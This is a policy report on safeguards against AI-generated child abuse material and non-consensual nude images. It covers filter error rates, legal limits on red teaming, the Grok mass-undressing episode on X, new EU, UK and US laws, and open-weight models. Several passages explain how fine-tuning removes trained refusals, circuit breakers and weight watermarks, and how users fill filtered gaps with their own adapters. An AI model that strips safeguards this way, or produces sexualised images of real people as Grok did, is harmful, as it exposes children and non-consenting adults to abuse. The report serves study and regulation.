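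Without an error rate for harmless requests, nobody outside the company can tell how many of them the filters block to achieve the low miss rate. The number could be large. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI reports that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. At that scale, wrongly blocking one harmless request in a thousand would turn away about 4 million a week. The 1.09% cannot be scaled up in the same way, because ordinary users rarely send prompts like those in the test.

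Performance figures for filters aimed at child abuse material have been even scarcer. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that platforms have relied on a very small number of classifiers whose makers published little about how well they work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for such images, along with details of its evaluation. The company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19% and reviewers would see far fewer innocent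 family photographs.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures cannot be compared directly, because the first two measure what happened after a flag and the third measures how much the classifier finds. Given these error rates, a flag should prompt a person to look at the picture, but should not by itself count as proof of a crime. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations that want to use the classifier must be able to review and report flagged content.

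### Why two filters may not be much better than one

Suppose a prompt filter and an output filter each miss 5% of harmful requests. Out of a million such requests, the first filter lets through 50,000. If the second filter's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 5% of those 50,000, and 2,500 harmful pictures reach users:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

But a case that gets past one filter is often difficult for the other as well, so the second number in the calculation should be the output filter's miss rate on requests the prompt filter has already missed. If that rate is 40%, then 20,000 pictures get through, eight times as many. If both filters fail on exactly the same cases, all 50,000 get through.

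Input and output filters are likely to make the same errors when one company trains both on similar examples. OpenAI uses the same safety model to check its image generator's inputs and outputs, although it also runs a separate check on the request beforehand. A developer can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same test set and counting the cases that both miss, which can't be worked out from each filter's separate miss rate.

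Extra filters also block more harmless requests. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block 1.99%, or 19,900 out of a million. The total is lower if the filters tend to block the same harmless requests.

### Limiting features and accounts

A company can restrict riskier features, such as editing photographs of real people, while letting everyone generate landscapes. People used this kind of feature in Grok to sexualise pictures of others. A company can also base access on who the user is and what they have done before. Metaphysic lets only its own employees use its models, which is very safe but impossible for a product aimed at the public.

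When OpenAI detects an attempt to find abuse material in ChatGPT, it now shows a warning, points the user towards help, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Starting with a short pause makes sense when the evidence comes from a fallible classifier, because it limits a wrongly flagged user's loss of access to a day while keeping more serious consequences for persistent offenders.

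Account limits fail when a banned user returns under another name. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, has improved its detection of banned users who open secondary accounts. Stricter identity checks would make returning harder but would also require honest users to provide more personal information.

### Testing for material that is illegal to make

Before release, developers hire people to attack their systems and look for weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. The testers try to produce forbidden output, and the developer uses their successes to retrain the model or adjust the filters. Testing fails when users later discover a method that no tester thought of, or when the developer changes the product after the test.

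Testing whether a model can generate child abuse material is especially difficult because a successful test would create an illegal image. In the UK, making or possessing such an image is a crime even if AI generated it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, explains in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence by producing one accidentally. Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that developers therefore could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked.

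A developer can test indirectly by checking whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic children, then judging whether it might combine the two. The developer can also confirm that its filters block the relevant prompts. Neither method shows what the model would do if a request got past the filters. In its review, Thorn calls for partnerships between companies and public bodies so that outsiders can do this testing lawfully.

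The UK has gone some way towards allowing such testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. They could check whether a tool was built or adapted to make prohibited material, and whether an ordinary tool can be used to make it. The power extends to extreme pornography and to intimate images of adults made without consent. The minister can charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it, and the regulations can make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government said that AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could become authorised testers. It also planned a group of experts to prevent leaks and support testers who find the work distressing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material*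 (2025).

These sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has a defence only once the minister has made regulations and authorised that tester. The Act also leaves testing voluntary. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but argued that testing should be mandatory. Govender's objection is strong because, although the defence will help developers who want to know what their models can do, others may still prefer not to find out. Ramakrishnan fears that developers will make this choice when what they learn can be used against them in court.

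The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence did not take effect at the same time as the testing power. According to the government's factsheet on the Act (2026), the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers whose models others misuse. The offence therefore gives developers of general-purpose models little new reason to improve their safeguards.

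### Monitoring and reporting after release

Once a product is in use, the company can review flagged requests, look for patterns across an account and act on complaints from users. Companies report confirmed abuse material to the authorities, usually through the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. They can also warn one another. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which platforms exchange signals about child sexual exploitation.

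Monitoring can reveal misuse that testers missed, and the developer can then retrain its filters, though too late for the first victims. Developers also see little or nothing of what people do with downloaded models. Investigators may struggle to use reports to NCMEC, which contained more than 100 million files in 2023, because police have to search them for children in immediate danger. Thorn's review asks companies to state, when they know, whether an image is AI-generated, altered or unaltered, and to include the prompt, so that police can prioritize identifying real victims.

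AI-generated child sexual abuse material has continued to grow despite these safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*. These figures do not show how much more there would have been without safeguards, and they include material from models that have none.

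### What the signatories did

The companies' own reports show in more detail how they have applied the 2024 principles. By January 2025, Civitai, which hosts image models made by others, had detected over 252,000 prompts that broke its rules, removed 183 models optimised for making child abuse images and banned 17,436 accounts, according to Thorn (2025). It had begun checking generated images as well as prompts. But it still did not assess models for child safety before hosting them, a gap that Thorn had noted in July 2024. In October, Civitai reported that it had made no further progress because it had other priorities.

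Metaphysic reported that it had audited all its training data and found no abuse material, and that all its models recorded the origin of their output. It had run two red-teaming exercises but did not yet test this way systematically. Invoke had reported 73 abusive prompts by October 2024, when it used another company's monitoring tool. By January 2025, after it had built its own tool, the total had risen to 2,822. Some of that increase may reflect more abuse, but better detection probably explains much of it. Invoke still did not fully check finished images.

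In a review published in October 2025, Thorn reported that the signatories as a group had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to make abuse images and filtered several training sets. But it found that model-hosting sites and search engines did not consistently screen out abusive tools, and that too few companies had dealt with the risk of a model combining innocent pictures of children with adult content. Thorn had also seen no meaningful measures to stop people using AI agents or coding tools to build nudification apps.

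The companies supplied these figures, and Thorn did not verify them. Most are also totals, such as the number of prompts blocked, with no estimate of how many harmful prompts got through. A company that blocks 250,000 abusive requests may be stopping nearly all the abusive requests it receives or only half.

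## The Grok image case and the legal duty to include safeguards

Outsiders can rarely measure how often an image generator's safeguards fail, because most companies deliver pictures to users privately. However, xAI's chatbot Grok posts pictures from a public account on X, which xAI owns. When people began using that account to digitally undress strangers at the end of 2025, researchers could collect the pictures and estimate how many there were.

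### Eleven days on X

On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users edit photographs of real people on the site with a click and a short instruction. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples of these instructions. Users could edit other people's photographs, and Grok posted the edited versions publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in Grok's image generation to 31 December. That day Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Some of the women in the images were actresses or musicians, while others appeared to be ordinary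 users. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, according to The Independent, though The New York Times dates the first restriction to 8 January. Grok's account then largely ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit generated content on Grok.

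At the start of January, X's safety team, like Musk, put the responsibility on users. By the middle of the month, X had also promised to stop Grok's account from producing such pictures and declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. X and xAI did not answer the New York Times' questions.

### What the estimates measured

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, made the most widely quoted estimate. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The table compares CCDH's results, as given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, with those of the New York Times.

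| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | A random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January |
| Method | AI-assisted classification | Two AI models, with a manual check of some results |
| What counted | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of images | 65% (12,995 in the sample) | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million in 11 days | At least 1.8 million in nine days |
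| Appearing to show children | About 23,000 (101 in the sample) | No separate estimate |

The totals differ partly because the New York Times left out men and children and aimed for a cautious figure. CCDH also used a broad definition, which would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. It counted pictures of people in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

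With a random sample of 20,000 images, chance alone would typically shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less certain because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and classification errors could widen it. If 20 of the 101 images showed young-looking adults, the estimate would fall by about 4,600. The 23,000 figure is a central estimate and includes pictures that may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although some commentators have since written of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

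Neither estimate measures how many people had agreed to the edits. CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or prompts or determined consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The number of victims is also unknown because one person may appear in hundreds of pictures. But both studies covered only Grok's public posts, so they missed everything people made in the app. Even the lower estimate shows abuse on a larger public scale than earlier tools had reached. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, although many were probably far more explicit than a bikini edit.

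### The product's part in the abuse

Changes to the product and the publicity around it probably explain why Grok's output grew fourteenfold in nine days. Musk's supporters blamed only the users who wrote the prompts, but people's wish to humiliate others is unlikely to have grown that much so quickly. Users no longer had to find a specialist website, copy a photograph to it and post the result, because Grok did everything in the thread where the photograph already was. Each picture also advertised the feature to whoever saw it.

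The effect of the new feature cannot be separated in these figures from that of Musk's posts two days later, and the figures cover all images, including harmless ones. The number of images fell significantly after the restriction to paying users, which is further evidence that design mattered, because the restriction did not change what people wanted. Some users may have moved to the app, so the fall on X may overstate how much abuse the restriction prevented.

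The company had also invested little in prevention. According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The staffing figure is better evidence of neglect than of deliberate removal, which would need evidence of what managers knew and decided.

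Editing a photo to put someone in a bikini may be a joke between friends or an attack on a classmate. On 14 January, X responded by refusing all such edits, whoever asked, a choice xAI could have made before launch. This blocks some harmless jokes, but the company doesn't have to guess whether the person pictured consented.

### Investigations and lawsuits

On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case against the company that runs X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect people from it. On 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a summary by the law firm Katten, explains that the Act treats AI pictures that users share on a social network like any other post.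 The Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate what Grok did on X far more easily than what it did elsewhere.

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. They found that accounts with no proof of age could still view some pornography on X. X fixed this fault, which had no direct link to the Grok reports. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case is still open, Ofcom has made no provisional finding against X, and another update is due before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases a court can also order internet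 providers to block a site. The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, is conducting a separate investigation.

As of 3 December, the European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If companies can leave products out of their own risk assessments, they can avoid this duty for the most dangerous ones.

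In the United States, California's attorney general announced an investigation in January, and xAI faces private lawsuits. Vergnolle mentions one accusation that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and a complaint alleging that it failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". In France, prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Nearly a year after the pictures appeared, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined X over them.

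### The EU ban, clause by clause

The case helped persuade EU lawmakers to ban some image generators. Until then, according to Euronews (2026), EU law had mostly treated nudification as a matter of content, privacy and transparency. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act by adding two prohibitions to Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden practices. They have applied since 2 December 2026, also the deadline for older generators to start marking their output.

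Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Subject to the limits below, nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system that generates such material. Consent must be explicit, informed and specific to the generated material, so posting a holiday photograph is not consent to a nude version of it.

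Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. It makes an exception where national law recognises a defence, such as for police work. The amendment's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front) extend this exception to legitimate red teaming. That could spare European developers the legal risk that British testers face, but only where national law provides the defence.

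Under paragraph 1a(a), a provider breaks these rules if it intends the system to make such material. The paragraph also covers general-purpose tools without that intent, but a regulator must then establish two things. The material must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features, without significant technical modification by the user. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

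This standard is close to negligence. A provider does not break the law just because one user gets past good safeguards, but it can break the law by having poor ones, even before anyone proves an injury. After January 2026, few companies whose tools edit photographs of people could say the misuse was unforeseeable. The outcome must also be reproducible, which excludes one-off results.

Most disputes will probably concern the word "adequate". The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment's official publication, list examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, filtering output and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" it, which sounds stricter,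 and neither passage sets a numerical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, about one in 200 prompts written to obtain forbidden sexual images still produced a harmful one. A regulator could consider that reliable prevention or, given billions of images a week, a serious gap.

Under paragraph 1a(b), a deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. An advertising agency does not break it by drawing landscapes with a generator that has weak safeguards, or by producing a nude by accident. A student who uses a generator at home to make a fake nude of a classmate is not a deployer, and criminal law applies instead.

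Paragraph 1b excludes edits to existing intimate pictures, such as brightening, that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. The recitals also exclude realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible and no sexually explicit activity is shown. The ban would therefore not cover many of the bikini edits that shocked the public, though they might still violate privacy or image rights. CCDH counted swimwear as sexualised, so its figure of 3 million can't be used to estimate how many pictures the ban would have stopped.

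Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million. Small companies face the lower figure, so a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. For a business that size, the power to take its product off the EU market matters more than the fine.

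National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The Commission handles systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, and starts with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. If X leaves Grok out of that assessment again, the Commission will have little to start from, although the AI Office can still open an investigation. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

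### Early evidence and criticism

Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main response to the law was to ask users to tick a box confirming consent. This falls well short of the recitals, under which a system intended for intimate pictures should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

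Mantzarlis also describes a test of ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Using an invented person avoided harming anyone, but it also meant the test could not prove a violation, because the ban protects only identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process uploads or set up a protected scheme for testing with photographs donated by volunteers. One morning is too soon to judge a ban, but the result shows how much depends on enforcement against small, elusive companies. The Commission has begun with larger companies, asking Apple, Google and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services.

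Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law while it was failing to vigorously enforce the Digital Services Act, which already required X to reduce the risks that Grok created. But the Act binds platforms, and many nudification sites are standalone tools that a fine against X would not have affected, so the new ban is easier to justify for those sites than for Grok.

Others worried that the ban would go too far. In April, while lawmakers were negotiating, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) called for banning only systems whose makers neither built adequate safeguards nor acted on misuse, and warned of side effects for open-source AI. The final text meets much of this criticism because general tools are judged on their safeguards and regulators can consider how a provider distributes its system. However, a general tool may be banned for lacking measures either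 to prevent misuse or to correct it, whereas AlgorithmWatch wanted a ban only if both were missing. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may clarify how much a provider has to do.

### British offences for users and toolmakers

The UK relies more on criminal law. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament passed this law in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the Grok scandal, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* recounts. Someone who asks Grok for such an image could now be prosecuted even if nobody else sees it.

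Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) describes the targets as providers and distributors of software designed to strip clothes from pictures. That description fits a site that advertises undressing much better than a general-purpose chatbot with weak filters, because the prosecution would have to connect the supply of the chatbot with the prohibited use. The EU wrote its second route, through missing safeguards, for products like the chatbot.

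The same Act closes part of the gap Ofcom encountered. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and block repeat uploads, and chatbots are due to come under the rules on illegal content.

Other countries also concentrate on punishing individuals, some more severely. Bailie (2026) reports in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that South Korea allows up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one. Such sentences may deter people who expect to be caught, but they give a developer no direct reason to change its product.

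### The Take It Down Act

The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

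The Act does not require developers to build any safeguards, and it does not make it an offence to create a picture without publishing it. Victims must find a picture before they can ask for its removal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports a rate of about 190 images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have produced nearly 550,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. The Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so the Act, like the EU ban, does not cover most bikini edits.

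### Claims for a defective product

In the United States, victims seeking compensation from a developer can argue that its product is defectively designed. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. For Grok, the obvious alternative is a generator that refuses to undress real people. X introduced roughly that rule 16 days after launch, so it was evidently feasible. Federal courts do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, but they may admit it to show that a better design was possible if the company disputes that. Comparable safeguards at other companies would be stronger evidence, which may be why the complaint against xAI refers to industry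 standards.

These claims face several obstacles, including disagreement among judges about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenage user's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. A developer may also rely on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. That defence is weaker for an image generator than for a social network because the company's own model produces the picture, although the user supplies the photograph and the instruction.

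The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking foreseeable use into account. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Victims will probably argue that the new Article 5 prohibitions are such rules. If a defect contributed to the damage, the company can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the user who wrote the prompt.

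The directive is of limited use to victims of fake nudes because it compensates only certain kinds of damage. Medically recognised harm to mental health counts, but a violation of privacy alone does not. A victim who develops depression may have a claim, while one who is humiliated for months but has no diagnosis must rely on other national laws. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so there may be no manufacturer to sue if the abuser used a model that a hobbyist shared for free.

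## Models whose weights anyone can download

When X decided in January to stop Grok's account from undressing people in images, it changed the service for every user at once. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do this, because people run their own copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back all the copies once the weights are public. The developer can still promise that it filtered the training data and tested the model before release, but not that the model will refuse a given request next year or that its images will carry a provenance mark.

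Whoever runs the model can leave out prompt filters, output filters and many marking tools, because these are separate programs. Other safeguards are part of the weights, so they come with the download. Users can weaken these by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Much fine-tuning has a harmless purpose, as when a publisher wants a model that draws in its house style. A popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that is cheap to make and easy to share.

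### How long each safeguard lasts

In tests, removing harmful material from the data before training has been the longest-lasting safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, filtering material related to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them. Their strictest filter dropped documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens of text over 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models were highly resistant to this training, and the filtering had not harmed their unrelated abilities. However, the attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a well-funded group could go much further.

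Refusals and similar safeguards, which developers add after the main training, are much weaker. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning undid them. Fine-tuning can also do this by accident. Circuit breaking, a safeguard in the comparison that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly became ineffective after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training added no harmful knowledge to the filtered models.

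Even a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. This weakness may matter more for pictures than for biology, because someone who wants fake nudes can easily supply the images that the developer left out. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, argue that cleaning the original dataset has limited effect because people train adapters on their own small collections, which they mostly do not disclose.

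Stable Diffusion 2 is the nearest thing to a real-world trial of filtering training data. Its developer, Stability AI, said in 2022 that it had removed sexual content from the data. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes research in which a later version generated a higher proportion of sexual content. Version 2 was also much less popular than the models before and after it. Filtering probably made the model less useful for pornography, but people who wanted pornography could choose another version, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

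A developer can also train a watermark into a language model's weights, which leaves no separate program to switch off. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a test of this method on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on instructions and answers, a detector with a 1% false positive rate found the watermark in 54.3% of the model's texts. Detection fell to 40.5% after 900 steps and 16.9% after 1,500. The method still performed better than the best earlier one throughout.

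Compression does less damage to watermarks. Many users store a model's parameters less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer, and *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that this posed little challenge to current watermarks, even though they lacked durability overall. *OpenStamp* (2026) points out that testing watermarks is difficult because, after fine-tuning on instructions, a mark can stay strong in general prose but weaken in the model's answers to instructions, which are what most chatbot users see. All these results are for text, so they don't show how long a mark would last in an image generator's weights.

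| Measure | Effect of further training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data removed before training | Held for 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' test | Users can supply what is missing |
| Trained refusals | Undone within several hundred steps or fewer | Innocent fine-tuning can remove them too |
| Watermark in the weights | Detection down to 16.9% after 1,500 steps in *OpenMarkX* | Fades as users adapt the model |
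| Marking by surrounding software | None, since it is outside the model | The user can simply leave it out |

The step counts come from different models and training sets, so they give only a rough ranking. Marks added by the software around a model are the least resistant to a hostile user, but they can work indefinitely in an app whose operator wants to keep them.

### Models made to imitate real people

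The best evidence on how people use open image models comes from hosting sites, where users share adapters. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Users downloaded these models almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 downloads each. One user had uploaded 975 of the models.

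The tag also covered people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone with a consumer-grade computer can make such a model from as few as 20 pictures of a person, so private individuals are at risk too.

The Oxford researchers also examined 15,349 variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and its larger rival Hugging Face. They classed 2,083 as made to imitate an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. Variants imitating an identifiable person made up 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion and 29% of those based on Flux, a newer and better model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai imitated real people.

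These figures cover tools and downloads, and nobody knows how many pictures people made or how many were sexual. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The count also leaves out models made at home or traded privately, which probably include the worst ones.

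Civitai also let users post "bounties", paid commissions for models or pictures, which show more directly what users wanted. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 sought imitations of real people, mostly female celebrities. For 24 of those, Civitai itself had rated at least one example image as adult material, which gave it grounds to look more closely.

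The pattern is similar for video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that a few open models produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online, and that a few sites, including Civitai, distribute most of their variants. The Internet Watch Foundation recorded a sharp rise in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, as open video models became much more widely available, according to its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The page also warns that the total depends on where analysts look and what the public reports, so the rise cannot be attributed entirely to new models.

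The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). It placed 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in them again. Filtering a model's original training data cannot prevent this fine-tuning.

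### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site has some of the control that the developer gives up. It can refuse an adapter, delete it or ban the person who uploaded it. Many people get their adapters from a few sites, and some uploaders are prolific, so a handful of decisions can affect millions of downloads.

For years Civitai used this control selectively. Its rules banned suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, and it ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there that offered photorealistic depictions of children, and took this as a sign that Civitai enforced its ban on them. Wagner and Cetinic examined the model files and found that, among popular models with readable training captions, about 5.6% contained terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. This shows that a site cannot rely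 on how uploaders advertise their models, though it does not prove that a model makes realistic abuse images, because many of the captions came from automatic tools built on an anime site's vocabulary.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a smaller rival under the same pressure soon announced "temporary" limits on pornographic and celebrity models. Payment processors thus achieved what the sites' own rules had not, though they are not accountable to anyone for what they choose to prohibit.

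Civitai gave uploaders notice before it deleted at least 50,000 models, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face in July 2025, under names such as "Test model". A separate website listed the person each file imitated. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's questions. The Oxford researchers thought Hugging Face's rule against publishing content without the consent of the people shown probably covered such models, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade them.

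The reporter traced the copies using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and their hashes. Hugging Face could run the same check on every upload at little cost. Uploaders could evade it by altering a file, so the site would also need a clear rule and action against repeat offenders. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could also demand evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. This would put the work on the uploader, who knows where the pictures came from. Neither measure would affect copies already on people's computers.

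### Why developers release weights anyway

Open release has large benefits, and some of the research in this section depended on it. Wagner and Cetinic could read training captions because they could download the adapters, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study how filtering works. Outsiders can test a closed model only through the access its owner allows, and the owner may change the model before anyone can repeat the test.

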